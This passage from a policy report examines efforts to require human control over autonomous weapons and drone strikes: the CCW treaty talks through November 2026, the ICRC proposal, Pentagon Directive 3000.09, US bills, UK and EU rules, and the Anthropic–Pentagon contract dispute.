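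Gubrud and Altmann note that states have regularly avoided dumdum bullets and blinding lasers, although the agreements banning them contain no compliance measures. But armies never needed those weapons much. Gubrud and Altmann acknowledge that some autonomous weapons could be of great military value, so the temptation to cheat would be stronger.

A national law would be easier to check than a treaty. A government that refuses to show foreign inspectors its targeting records might show them to its own courts, or to a parliamentary committee with security clearance. An official who could choose fifty strikes at random, read the full records and question the officers would not need hashes to protect military secrets, though hashes would still help expose forged records. The official could find out whether the country's own officers were considering each attack before approving it, but would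 learn nothing about other countries' drones.

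## Attempts to put human control into a treaty

A national law on drone strikes does not bind the country's enemies, so campaigners also want an international rule. Governments have been discussing one since 2013, mostly in Geneva under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW). The talks cover autonomous weapons, not armed drones in general, and the drafts would not require a person to approve every strike. In November 2026 governments failed to agree to negotiate even a rule looser than that.

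### How one state can stop a treaty

States adopted the CCW in 1980 as a general treaty to which they can add protocols on particular weapons. The existing protocols cover mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers, among others (News, *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?*, 2026). A protocol binds only the states that accept it, so if the other parties wrote one on autonomous weapons, Russia could decline to join.

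Russia can block a protocol requiring human control because the 128 parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons decide by consensus, which in practice gives each of them a veto. A government that never intends to sign a protocol may still want to veto it, because its own weapons would look illegitimate if a hundred other states joined.

States first gave the CCW a mandate to discuss autonomous weapons in 2013, and experts met in each of the next three years. In 2016 the parties set up a Group of Governmental Experts, according to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*. According to Transformer's *A false choice risks undermining action on autonomous weapons*, states agreed in 2019 on guiding principles under which the law of armed conflict applies to the weapons and humans remain responsible for decisions about using them.

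The parties hold a review conference every five years, and the 2021 conference could have started negotiations. Forty countries wanted new law by then, but the parties agreed only to ten days of talks in 2022. Human Rights Watch (2021) held Russia, the United States, India and Israel mainly responsible for blocking negotiations.

In 2023 the parties told the experts to formulate "a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature" (United Nations, 2025). This wording allowed governments that wanted a treaty and governments that opposed one to work on the same document. The group met formally for 30 days over three years, while its Dutch chair, Robert in den Bosch, kept revising a draft known as the rolling text. Meanwhile, support for negotiations grew. Reaching Critical Will's *Group of Governmental Experts on autonomous weapons digs into details* (2025) describes a joint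 statement by 42 states as a highlight of the September 2025 session. By August 2026 more than 70 states had said they were ready to negotiate on the basis of the experts' text, according to Stop Killer Robots (2026).

### The Red Cross proposal

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the law of armed conflict, has proposed a treaty that would ban autonomous weapons that target people and those whose effects users cannot anticipate and limit. It would restrict all other autonomous weapons.

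The ICRC's *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) gives exact wording for the ban on targeting people. The ban covers any autonomous weapon that would be triggered by "the presence, proximity or contact of one or more persons", and any weapon whose target profile, the stored description of what it attacks, represents a person. The quoted phrase closely follows the 1997 landmine treaty's definition of an anti-personnel mine.

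The ICRC finds it hard to imagine realistic combat in which such a weapon would not put civilians, or wounded or surrendering soldiers, at serious risk. It also worries that armed groups and criminals would acquire these weapons, and that police would start using them even though human rights law allows police to use force only as a last resort.

The most important restriction on the remaining autonomous weapons is that they could attack only "military objectives by nature", such as tanks, warships and military radars. The law of war also lets soldiers attack ordinary objects that the enemy is using, but the enemy may stop using them. The ICRC's example is a civilian bus that carries troops for a while and then goes back to carrying passengers. A drone trained to recognise the bus would not detect the change. Earlier versions of the rolling text contained a restriction of this kind, but the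 July 2026 draft did not, and the ICRC asked the experts to put it back.

Like Stop Killer Robots' treaty, the proposal is stricter about attacks on people than a rule that a human must approve every strike, and looser about attacks on military equipment. It would let a drone search empty land for tanks and destroy the first one it found. It does not apply when people choose the target.

The limit to objectives that are military by nature would also make the case of the drone in Zaporizhzhia clearer. Under a rule requiring human approval, Russia could say that somebody had approved an attack on the petrol station. Under the Red Cross proposal, that claim would not help Russia if the software chose the target, because a petrol station's propane supply is not military by nature.

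The proposal seems better than an approval rule at keeping software from targeting civilians, but it does little to satisfy someone who thinks a human being must consider each death. A drone whose target profile represents a tank could still attack it, because the ban on targeting people would not protect the three or four people usually inside. The ICRC would presumably answer that a tank crew is a lawful target and that its main concern is people who are not. That is reasonable, but it means the ICRC and the philosophers who argue from dignity want different treaties.

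### What the experts' draft required

The experts held their final session from 31 August to 4 September 2026. The UN's disarmament office (UNODA, 2026) lists the drafts they worked from, including one that the chair circulated in July and a revision dated 3 September.

How the experts defined an autonomous weapon determines which drones a treaty based on their work would cover. The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (December 2025) defines it as a weapon that can find, choose and attack a target without a human operator intervening. According to an automatic transcript by the United Nations, the chair explained on the last day that the group understood its final definition to depend on what a system can do, whatever its designers intended. Sending a weapon against a particular enemy formation that officers have picked out does not make the weapon autonomous. The weapon is autonomous if they give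 it a category, such as any tank, and it works out which objects belong to that category. Lipa's attack on the warehouse would probably fall outside this definition, while a drone that hunts for radars would fall inside it.

The December draft stated that "context-appropriate human judgement and control is needed" to keep the use of these weapons lawful. It listed five measures that states should take:

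1. Operate the weapon under a responsible chain of command, in which a human assesses the legal obligations and pays due regard to ethics.
2. Limit the types of target, the duration, the area and the number of attacks, so that the people responsible can anticipate and control the effects.
3. Prevent the weapon from significantly changing its own mission without human intervention.
4. Make sure that someone can deactivate it in time, or that it can destroy or disable itself.
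5. Confine it to a defined perimeter and to military objects.

An army could take all five measures without approving any particular attack. It could set the area and duration of an operation, then let the drones find their own targets within those limits. The drafts were therefore much weaker than an approval rule even before any text was deleted.

### The deletions of September 2026

On 26 September the Washington Post reported that American and Russian diplomats had removed several safeguards from a draft UN agreement, including a requirement that humans review military targets identified by AI before an attack. The newspaper relied on three unnamed people familiar with the talks and on documents it had seen. NV's *U.S. and Russia remove ethical safeguards from draft U.N. agreement* (2026) and IANS's *US, Russia weaken UN killer-AI safeguards* (2026) both repeat the Post's story, so they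 are not independent evidence for it.

The December draft had no clause in those words. The closest was the first measure in the list above, under which a human would assess the legal obligations, "in particular with regard to the effects of the identification, selection and engagement functions". This is much vaguer than a duty to check each target.

A duty to check each target would also have fitted badly with the rest of the draft. If a person had to check every target before the weapon attacked it, the weapon would not be selecting targets without human intervention, as the draft's definition of autonomous requires. The clause would in effect have banned the weapons that the other paragraphs were meant to regulate. The clause would make more sense if it concerned lists of targets that AI produces before a launch. Unless the experts added a much stronger clause between December and September,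 they probably deleted something weaker than the news reports suggest.

The other deletions are better documented. Human Rights Watch's *UN talks on killer robots ends with calls for negotiations growing* (2026) lists them, and the chair explained one at the 3 September session, which is automatically transcribed in the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026).

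| What the experts removed | Evidence for the removal |
|---|---|
| A duty not to make, acquire or transfer autonomous weapons that nobody can use lawfully | The chair, who took it out himself on 3 September |
| Predictability, reliability, traceability and explainability | Human Rights Watch; the Post's unnamed sources also mention the first two |
| Ethical considerations | Human Rights Watch and the Post's unnamed sources |
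| References to design and development | Human Rights Watch |
| International law other than the law of armed conflict | Human Rights Watch |
| Human review of targets identified by AI | The Post's unnamed sources and documents |

Removing the word "predictable" especially weakens the ICRC's proposal. The ICRC had wanted to keep that requirement alongside the ban on weapons whose effects nobody can anticipate, because together they would put the existing rule against indiscriminate attacks into practice. Limiting the text to the law of armed conflict is a problem for anyone concerned about drone strikes outside war zones, where human rights law sets the stricter standard.

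Human Rights Watch names Russia and the United States among the states that insisted on changes to widely supported provisions. IANS reports, citing the Post's sources, that diplomats from the two countries spent nearly 15 hours revising the document on the final day, with the cameras off and civil society observers out of the room. Each delegation had about ten legal experts, almost twice as many as many other countries had. Neither government answered the newspaper's questions. Austria's delegate later complained at a preparatory meeting of important deletions and last-minute changes by "a few delegations", but did not name them, according to an automatic transcript (United Nations, *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*).

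The chair removed the paragraph on making and transferring weapons before the final night, so the two powers were not to blame for everything. Some delegations would not accept "shall" because it sounded like a treaty, and the chair thought "should" might weaken duties states already had. Austria and Brazil said they regretted the loss, but neither tried to block the text over it.

The group adopted its report by consensus. According to the chair's summary to the preparatory meeting, the report still requires control and human judgement to ensure that states comply with the law, and specifies how they should exercise both. Human Rights Watch found that the report also restricts weapons that cannot comply with the law.

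The order of the words may matter. The December draft had "human judgement and control", but in September both the chair and the Turkish delegate spoke of "control and human judgment". If the adopted text uses the September order, a government could argue that only the judgement has to be human and that software may supply the control. Human Rights Watch writes "human control and judgment" and does not mention any change, so the order may not be significant.

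Some governments have already stated narrow interpretations. Türkiye told the group that the references to control and human judgement create no new legal standards and do not require "constant direct human control" at every phase of a weapon's use. Russia said at the preparatory meeting that human control is important, but that states should decide its forms and methods for themselves.

### The review conference of November 2026

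Human Rights Watch reported that 76 states supported negotiations by September. Seventy of them were CCW parties, about 55 per cent of all parties to the convention. *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026), a joint appeal by Human Rights Watch, Amnesty International and Stop Killer Robots, asked the conference for a one-year mandate to negotiate a protocol. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama formally proposed launching negotiations.

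The conference opened on 16 November, and Russia immediately objected to the agenda. It also kept out observers, including the European Union, and delegates had to continue informally to get round its veto. Stanciuc (2026) gives this account in *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’*, relaying reporting by Politico and NPR.

*Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) gives the most detailed account of the final days. Løvold works for Lex International, a group that wants a treaty, and bases some of his account on hallway conversations. The table follows his description of how the proposed mandate shrank.

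| Time | Proposed mandate | What it gave up |
|---|---|---|
| Early in the week | Negotiate a legally binding protocol by 2028 | Nothing yet; a clear majority backed it |
| Friday afternoon | Negotiate a "framework protocol" | Mostly codifies existing law, with new rules only "where appropriate" |
| Friday night | An instrument with "binding and non-binding elements" | Any presumption that the result would be a protocol |
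| About 2:00 on Saturday | "Negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions" | Any mention of binding elements |
| By 3:30 | "Elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" | The word "negotiate", and the prohibitions and restrictions |

Russia's head of delegation reportedly said he had no instructions from Moscow to agree to negotiations of any kind. The conference's Swiss president publicly confirmed that some delegations had objected to the word "negotiate" but did not name them, according to Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*, citing the Swiss broadcaster RTS.

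Løvold also blames the United States. NPR reported that on the first day it proposed five more years of talks about optional guidelines. This was consistent with its 2024 submission to the UN, which said that the existing law of war applies to the use of any weapon system. The United States may have been content to let Russia object to the choice of verbs.

China's position is less clear. In 2021 Human Rights Watch counted it among the 40 countries that wanted new law on autonomous weapons, but China wanted that law to cover only their use, which would have let it keep developing and making them. At the preparatory meeting in September 2026, China supported continuing to develop rules within the CCW and hoped for a "mutually acceptable mandate". It did not say whether the rules should be binding.

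Accounts of the European states' positions conflict, or at least rest on different kinds of evidence. Two unnamed EU diplomats told Politico that Britain had resisted binding rules, along with the United States, South Korea, Japan, Türkiye and Israel. Türkiye's own statement in September is consistent with this, since it opposed using the experts' work as the basis for a binding instrument. In its statement that month, Britain welcomed the report and asked for a new mandate to build on it, but did not say whether the result should be binding. South Korea and Japan had broadly supported the chair's revised draft, which was not binding. Politico reported that France wanted a hybrid document with binding and non-binding parts, and that Germany wanted an "international instrument". Austria, Belgium and Ireland wanted a protocol, but compromised in the final hours, along with Brazil, because they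 feared leaving with nothing.

### Two years to elaborate an instrument

The mandate that the parties adopted early on 21 November gives the group of experts two years to develop an instrument, so the group begins drafting in 2027 and reports in 2028. The group will also recommend the instrument's legal status, including whether it should become a binding protocol, according to News' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026). The parties would still have to agree by consensus to adopt a protocol.

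Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called this a "significant achievement" and said a legally binding instrument was still possible. The ICRC regretted that the conference had "failed to agree to a clear and immediate negotiation mandate". Løvold thinks states serious about the problem will now have to go elsewhere.

The change of verb probably matters less than it seemed during the night's arguments. UN committees have "elaborated" binding treaties before, including the cybercrime convention that the General Assembly adopted in 2024, which Russia itself had promoted. Dropping "prohibitions and restrictions" was a bigger concession, because the experts no longer have to forbid anything. Still, since 2023 they could only formulate the elements of an instrument, and now they have to write one. Nakamitsu is right that this is progress, although Russia and the United States can each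 stop it in 2028 as easily as they could in 2026.

### The General Assembly

Governments that want a treaty have been building support in the UN General Assembly, where no state has a veto. The Assembly passed its first resolution on autonomous weapons in December 2023 by 152 votes to 4, and another a year later by 166 to 3. After the first resolution, the Secretary-General reported in 2024 on governments' views. *Politically unacceptable, morally repugnant, and should be banned*, a commentary on his report, notes that he called the Assembly the most inclusive forum. He encouraged the Assembly to take up the subject alongside the Geneva talks and repeated his call for a binding instrument by 2026.

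In October 2026, 163 states supported a resolution in the Assembly's First Committee, which deals with disarmament. The ICRC described it as a call to negotiate an instrument. The full Assembly usually votes on the committee's resolutions in December, so it had not yet voted when the Geneva conference ended.

The majority in New York is less solid than it looks. More than twice as many states voted for the October resolution as had backed negotiations on the experts' text in September. This is partly because the Assembly has 193 members and the CCW only 128 parties, and probably also because Assembly resolutions on disarmament are not binding, so voting for one commits a government to almost nothing. A state can vote for "an instrument" in New York and still oppose a binding one in Geneva. The Assembly vote has also barely changed since 2024, so the campaign seems to have won over nearly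 every state it can this way.

The UN General Assembly can also adopt treaties. In 2013, after Iran, Syria and North Korea blocked consensus on an arms trade treaty, its supporters took the finished text to the Assembly, which adopted it by a large majority. The Assembly could adopt a treaty on autonomous weapons in the same way if someone first drafted an acceptable text.

### A treaty without the main drone powers

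Supporters could also negotiate a treaty outside the UN altogether. Human Rights Watch pointed out in 2021 that states had made the landmine and cluster munitions treaties through independent processes. A like-minded group can move quickly and need not weaken its text to satisfy Russia. Its treaty might also influence states that don't join, because governments dislike being seen to use weapons that most of the world has banned.

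A treaty requiring human control could fail to attract major military powers or keep all its members, as the cluster munitions treaty has. Russia, Ukraine, China and the United States have not joined that treaty. Russia and Ukraine have both fired cluster munitions in their war, and the United States supplied some of Ukraine's. Lithuania, which fears a Russian attack, left the treaty in 2025. Autonomous drones would put similar pressure on a new treaty. Poland or Finland would find it hard to comply if Russia had not joined and Russian jamming brought down every drone that needed an operator.

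A strong argument for staying in Geneva is that a treaty that included the main drone powers would bind both sides of a war. But at the preparatory meeting Russia said that it saw no convincing reason for new restrictions and that each state should choose its own form of control. A protocol that satisfied Russia would therefore have almost no effect on Russian drones. A strict treaty without Russia would not affect them either, but it would restrain the states that joined.

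Transformer disputes the view that anything short of a binding treaty is a failure. A non-binding text could still be useful. Armies could copy its limits on area, duration and number of attacks into their own rules, and officers could then be punished for ignoring them. This would work best in armies that already want to follow the law.

An independent treaty seems the better route to a real prohibition, and little prevents states from preparing one while the experts in Geneva finish their two years of work. Even in talks on such a treaty, supporters of an approval rule would start with few allies, because the ICRC and the large campaign groups want the two-part design.

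## National laws, military policies and company contracts

Until states agree on a treaty, each country's own laws and military orders determine who authorises a drone strike. In 2026 the debate also extended to the contracts under which companies sell AI to armed forces. No published American, British or EU rule on autonomous weapons requires a person to approve every strike. Sponsors and journalists have said that several American bills would require this, but most of those bills are worded more loosely.

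### Directive 3000.09

The main American rule is Directive 3000.09, a Pentagon order issued in November 2012 by Ashton Carter, then deputy defence secretary. According to the Federation of American Scientists, it was meant to reduce failures that could lead to "unintended engagements", meaning attacks on people or things that nobody meant to attack. The Pentagon revised it in January 2023 but left its core unchanged, according to the official announcement in ASDNews' *DOD Updates Autonomy in Weapons System Directive* (2023).

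The Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023) applies to the whole department, including the commands that fight wars and the offices that buy weapons. It does not apply to the CIA, which carried out many of the American drone strikes in Pakistan. The directive is not a statute, so the Pentagon can rewrite it without congressional approval.

The directive does not ban autonomous weapons or require a human in the loop, though journalists have often reported that it does. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) explains that American policy does not prohibit these weapons, and that "appropriate levels of human judgment" need not involve manual control. But people must be involved more broadly in deciding how, when, where and why to use the weapon. A 2018 American government paper called "appropriate" a flexible term whose meaning could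 differ between weapons, kinds of warfare and even functions of the same weapon.

The directive does require a person to choose the target of a semi-autonomous weapon. The operator must select an individual target or a specific group, such as a particular formation of tanks. The software may then track the target, decide when to fire and guide the weapon to the target. Lipa's drone would be semi-autonomous because he had picked the warehouse. If he had told it to look for any Russian vehicle, it would have been autonomous, and the Pentagon would have had to give that type of drone an extra review.

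The directive excludes munitions that an operator guides manually, including laser-guided ones, so it does not apply to the missile that a Reaper's sensor operator steers with a laser. A general approves a Reaper strike because commanders' orders and the rules of engagement require it, and a president or defence secretary can loosen both. Campaigners who want to put today's Reaper procedure into law would therefore gain little by turning the directive into a statute.

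### The senior review

Autonomous weapons go through the extra review twice. The Pentagon's policy chief, its research chief and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must all approve a weapon before formal development. The policy chief, the vice chairman and the head of acquisition must then approve it before the armed forces use it.

At the first review, the officials check that the design allows appropriate human judgment, accounts for risks to people and things that are not targets, and keeps attacks within the time and area that commanders intend. At the second, they look for evidence from realistic tests, including tests of how the weapon performs when an enemy tries to interfere. They also check that trained operators can understand the controls and that engineers can reprogram the weapon quickly if it behaves in unintended ways. Lawyers review the weapon at both stages. If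 the Pentagon later makes a substantial change to the algorithms, the types of target or the places where it plans to use the weapon, it has to start the review process again.

This test is fairly demanding, but it covers the weapon rather than individual strikes. If the officials approved a radar-hunting drone in 2027, an officer who launched one in 2029 would have to act with appropriate care and obey the law of war and the rules of engagement, but the directive would not require anyone to approve the particular radar it attacked.

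Some autonomous weapons are exempt from the senior review. One exemption covers software that selects and attacks "materiel" targets (equipment) under an operator's supervision, to defend a staffed base or a crewed vehicle or ship against an attack too fast or too large for people to handle. It also covers the defence of uncrewed vehicles on operations, so it is wider than the exemption Gubrud and Altmann proposed, which applied only where people were at risk. It may also allow attacks that kill people, because equipment such as an attacking speedboat usually has a crew. Another exemption covers autonomous weapons that use certain non-lethal means, such as jamming, against equipment.

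In cases of "urgent military need", the deputy defence secretary can waive the senior review. The weapon must still be designed to allow appropriate human judgment, but the senior officials no longer check that it is. Since the 2026 defence act, the Pentagon has had to tell the defence committees in Congress about any waiver within 30 days, with the reasons, a description of the weapon and the expected duration (U.S. Congress' *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, Section 1061*). A new drone could fly hundreds of missions before any legislator heard of the waiver, and the Pentagon may put details in a classified annex.

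Outsiders know little about how the review works in practice. DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023) reports that officials repeatedly declined to say which weapons had been through it. Congress has since required annual reports on the approval and deployment of lethal autonomous weapons until the end of 2029, and the 2026 act requires those reports to cover legal reviews as well. The reports give the committees a way to check the process, but the public still cannot tell whether the review has ever blocked a weapon.

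### The order to revise the directive

On 5 June 2026 President Trump gave the Pentagon 90 days to update the directive and told it to review the text every year after that. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) criticises earlier administrations for slowing the adoption of AI with "undue bureaucracy", and orders officials to remove unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* notes that the directive had never had a fixed revision cycle. A yearly review makes some sense for a technology that changes this fast, but it also gives each defence secretary a regular chance to loosen the rules.

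The memorandum does not require a human to approve strikes. It calls for AI systems that respect the chain of command, and it makes commanders at every level responsible for protecting Americans' civil liberties. It also calls for "controllability", defined as the ability to monitor a system's operation and outcomes and "take corrective action as needed". On a loose reading, an officer could meet that definition by grounding the remaining drones after one had hit the wrong house.

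Ruben Gallego, a Democratic senator, objected a week later. Gallego (2026) argued mainly from military interest, which should matter even to officials who have no interest in the ethics of autonomous killing. American forces depend on allies who let them use bases and airspace, and an ally might withdraw that permission if an American drone killed its citizens or soldiers. An enemy who understood this could trick a hastily introduced weapon into causing such an incident. Gallego asked the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, whether anyone had assessed that risk, whether the Pentagon had briefed allies about autonomous weapons on their territory, and whether the group developing the weapons had any staff dedicated to preventing civilian harm.

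The deadline for the new version was 3 September 2026. It is not clear whether the Pentagon met it, so the 2023 text described above may no longer be in force. A 2023 law requires the Pentagon to notify the defence committees of any change within 30 days and explain it, but the Pentagon does not have to wait for their agreement.

The Pentagon is reorganising to use many more drones. On 30 September Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command, due to begin operating by October 2027, according to Vincent's *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (2026).

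### Bills in Congress

Members of Congress began drafting limits on autonomous weapons in March 2026, at the height of the Pentagon's dispute with the AI company Anthropic. Axios' *Dems drafting AI guardrails for autonomous weapons, domestic spying* (2026) reported that Adam Schiff, a Democratic senator, hoped to attach his proposal to the annual defence authorisation bill. Congress passes that bill nearly every year, so measures that would fail on their own can pass as part of it.

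Another Democrat, Elissa Slotkin, introduced the first bill, the AI Guardrails Act. Her office said that it "ensures humans are the ones authorizing when and how" autonomous lethal weapons are fired (Office of Senator Slotkin), which is almost exactly what campaigners for mandatory authorisation want. But the bill's text would forbid lethal force by autonomous weapons only "without appropriate levels of human judgment and supervision" (U.S. Senate, 2026). Except for the words "and supervision", this is the directive's own standard. The Pentagon had no guideline that AI cannot decide on its own to kill, and the bill would not create one, although NBC News, in a report carried by WCBM, described the bill as writing an existing guideline of that kind into law.

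Slotkin's bill would require other uses of AI in autonomous weapons to be consistent with the directive "dated January 25, 2023", so a later revision of the directive could not weaken the rules for those uses. Responsible Statecraft reported that the defence secretary could waive the bill's limits on autonomous weapons in "extraordinary circumstances" affecting national security. It also reported that critics objected to the lack of a definition of "appropriate".

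Schiff's bill, the *Human Authority in Lethal Operations Act of 2026* (HALO Act), sounds closest to an approval rule. It was introduced in the U.S. Senate on 8 June 2026 and went to the Armed Services Committee. Gizmodo reported in *Democrats Want a Military AI Restriction Law Following Anthropic’s Pentagon Fallout* that the bill would give a human commander the final say over any course of action taken by an autonomous weapon. It would also require detailed records of how the military selected targets, and protect whistleblowers. The rule's strictness would depend on whether the commander must approve each attack beforehand. The bill's official title refers to "design and safety requirements", which could mean that a weapon only has to be built so that a commander can overrule it.

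In July, members of both parties proposed the Human Authority over Autonomous Weapons Act in the House. According to Axios' *Bipartisan lawmakers push human oversight of AI weapons* (2026), the bill would subject any intentionally lethal use of an autonomous or AI-enabled weapon to "human oversight, approval, or a human-in-the-loop". The "or" weakens the bill because oversight alone would be enough. Changing it to "and" would make the bill something like the rule campaigners want.

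The same bill has a stronger provision on targets picked by AI. For five years after the bill became law, commanders would have to verify these targets with a source that does not use AI. If software flagged a truck as a missile launcher, a human analyst might have to examine the original pictures. This could catch errors that an officer who saw only the software's output would miss. Courts or officials would have to decide what counts as a non-AI source, though, because AI increasingly filters the pictures and translates the intercepted calls that analysts use. The bill exempts missile defence.

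The Senate's draft defence bill for 2027 has the best prospects of any proposal. Liang (2026), in *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*, traces its text on autonomy mainly to a bill by two senior Democrats, Jack Reed and Chris Coons, and substantial parts to one by Mark Kelly and Suhas Subramanyam. The committee's Republican majority accepted the text. Under the draft, commanders and operators would exercise "ultimate human responsibility" over the use of force. The bill would ban applying lethal force "without incorporation of appropriate levels of human judgment", according to Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Fears Lead to Proposed Ban on AI Killer Robots, Spying* (2026).

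The draft defines this vague standard more concretely than the directive does. Operators would have to be able to supervise the weapon, intervene or end the attack, and take manual control if something fails. The Pentagon would have to keep the data and logic behind each target selection, and maintain a register of failures and near misses. The draft would also make the directive's senior review a legal requirement.

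These duties could be hard to meet for drones that lose contact. A drone built without a radio would seem to breach them, since nobody could supervise it or call it off. Lipa's drone had a working link until the last part of its dive, and the Pentagon could argue that this was enough. The Senate text might therefore forbid an unsupervised drone from finishing an attack that a person had approved, even though it would let a supervised drone choose its own target.

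Testing also looks like a weak point in enforcement. The draft gives much of it to the Pentagon's operational test office, whose budget the Pentagon had asked to cut by two-thirds.

| Proposal | Status by July 2026 | Could software attack a target that nobody had approved? |
|---|---|---|
| AI Guardrails Act | Introduced in the Senate in March | Yes, with "appropriate" judgment and supervision |
| HALO Act | Referred to the Senate Armed Services Committee in June | Probably not, if a commander has the final say before each attack |
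| Senate defence bill for 2027 | Approved by committee on 10 June | Yes, if people can supervise and intervene |
| House defence bill for 2027 | Approved by committee on 5 June | Yes, because it leaves the details to the Pentagon |
| Human Authority over Autonomous Weapons Act | Proposed in the House in July | Yes, if "oversight" is enough |

The House defence bill only tells the Pentagon to update its directive and take account of many of the issues in the Senate text. Negotiators from the two chambers normally reconcile the versions towards the end of the year. Liang called the Senate provisions' path uncertain. Even if they survive intact, they would make the current standard law, with better records and a firmer duty to supervise, but would not require anyone to approve each strike.

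### Britain, the European Union and Germany

British policy rules out weapons that identify, select and attack targets without "context-appropriate human involvement". The Ministry of Defence adopted that phrase in the 2022 paper *Ambitious, Safe, Responsible*. According to The Cove, an Australian Army website, British doctrine treats such involvement as the way to achieve meaningful human control, and a ministry manual of November 2024 uses a different term, "appropriate human oversight".

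The policy binds the ministry and the armed forces, but ministers can change it without a vote in Parliament. It does not require a person to approve each strike. The 2022 paper allows people to exercise control by supervising a weapon in real time or by setting its operating limits beforehand. Article 36 had told the government in 2013 that setting limits was clearly not sufficient. Campaigners persuaded the ministry to use their phrase, but the ministry applies it to a weaker requirement than they wanted.

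In December 2023, a House of Lords committee criticised the policy in its report *Proceed with Caution* and asked the government to adopt a working definition of autonomous weapons. The government declined. The committee had the better argument, because a promise never to use a certain kind of weapon means little if nobody outside the ministry can tell which weapons it covers.

The European Union's binding restriction applies to funding. Regulation 2021/697, which set up the European Defence Fund, bars the fund from financing lethal autonomous weapons that lack the possibility of meaningful human control over selecting and engaging targets in strikes against humans. The fund has about €8 billion for 2021 to 2027. The Commission cannot waive the rule for urgent need, but the rule allows funding for early-warning systems and defensive countermeasures.

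The EU regulation applies to companies and research institutes seeking EU funding for a project, so a member state can still pay for the same weapon with its own money. The regulation also requires only that human control be possible. A drone might meet that requirement by having a mode in which an operator approves each target, even if its buyers never used that mode. And because the exclusion covers strikes against humans, a developer could argue that it doesn't apply to an anti-tank drone, although tanks have crews. A rule that did require human approval could still use the same method of attaching conditions to funding, since a government can refuse to buy a weapon much more easily than it can inspect one in a war zone. The EU's AI Act doesn't require approval for these weapons either, because it exempts systems used exclusively for military purposes.

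Germany has taken a firmer tone. Its 2021 coalition agreement rejected extrajudicial killing by drones and lethal autonomous weapons removed from human control, but allowed armed drones to protect German soldiers abroad under binding and transparent conditions. This combination would appeal to many people who want a human decision without abolishing armed drones. But a coalition agreement is a political promise between parties, which courts don't enforce. A government can depart from it without a formal waiver, and the government that made this one left office in 2025.

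### Anthropic and the Pentagon

In 2025 the Pentagon signed agreements worth up to $200 million each with four AI companies, including Anthropic, which makes Claude, and OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT. Anthropic's terms did not allow the military to use Claude in fully autonomous weapons or for mass surveillance of Americans. On 9 January 2026, Hegseth ordered his department to require suppliers to accept "any lawful use" of their models, according to Liang. Around the same time, Axios reported, the use of AI in the American raid that captured the Venezuelan president, Nicolás Maduro, raised tensions between Anthropic and the Pentagon over those limits.

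Anthropic refused to remove them. In a public statement in late February, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that current AI models were not reliable enough to select and attack targets without a person, and that using them this way would endanger soldiers and civilians. He supported the partly autonomous weapons used in Ukraine and thought that fully autonomous weapons might one day be necessary for defence.

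In response, Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and the Pentagon designated the company a supply-chain risk, a label meant for firms that might let an enemy sabotage American systems. Anthropic sued, arguing that the government was punishing it for its views. In March a federal judge in California temporarily blocked the measures before her, but in April an appeals court in Washington declined to suspend a separate designation.

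The government argues against limits of this kind in its June memorandum, on the grounds that trust in the military rests on an unbroken chain of command, from elected leaders down to the people who carry out a mission. A company's executives are outside that chain. If they can decide which lawful operations their product will support, they hold some power over national defence that no voter gave them. An officer who relies on a model to sort incoming threats also needs to know that the supplier will not switch it off or alter it during an attack. The memorandum therefore directs agencies to ensure that no company can disable or materially modify an AI system the forces depend on without the government's knowledge and approval. The Pentagon also maintained that its policy already made a human responsible for lethal force, so Anthropic's restriction was unnecessary.

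The argument about switching off a system is strong, but it does not justify punishing a company for the terms it offers. A clause that everyone has read before signing will not surprise an officer in battle, and the Pentagon can buy elsewhere if it dislikes the clause. The claim that existing policy made the clause unnecessary is weaker, because the directive permits fully autonomous weapons and so provides less than Anthropic was asking for.

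The memorandum nonetheless made it riskier for suppliers to insist on such clauses. It requires officials, as far as the law allows, to end contracts with companies, including subcontractors, that repeatedly act against its policies. Agency heads may grant exceptions of up to a year. The law firm Crowell & Moring reads the requirement as an order to end contracts with AI companies that want to limit how the government uses their products (*National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI*, 2026).

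### OpenAI's terms and the employees' demands

OpenAI announced an agreement with the Pentagon within hours of the break with Anthropic. The agreement allows all lawful uses. According to the contract language the company published, the military will not use OpenAI's system to independently direct autonomous weapons where law, regulation or Pentagon policy requires human control.

That condition depends entirely on what the law and the policy require. Since the directive does not demand manual control, OpenAI's clause may rarely forbid anything. OpenAI also said it would supply its models only through the cloud, which makes them hard to install in a drone that must work without a connection, and would keep its own safety systems and security-cleared staff involved. These safeguards may restrain the Pentagon more than the clause does, but they would not stop officers from using a cloud model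 to draw up a list of targets and then sending simpler drones to attack them.

During the dispute, hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees signed an open letter, *We Will Not Be Divided*, asking their executives to stand with Anthropic and refuse to let the Pentagon use their models for domestic mass surveillance or for killing people autonomously without human oversight. In March Caitlin Kalinowski, who led OpenAI's robotics work, resigned over the agreement. She said lethal autonomy without human authorisation was a line that had deserved more deliberation.

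In 2018 thousands of Google employees protested against Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to analyse drone footage. Google responded by letting the contract lapse and promising not to build AI for weapons. But other companies took over the work, and Google dropped the promise in 2025.

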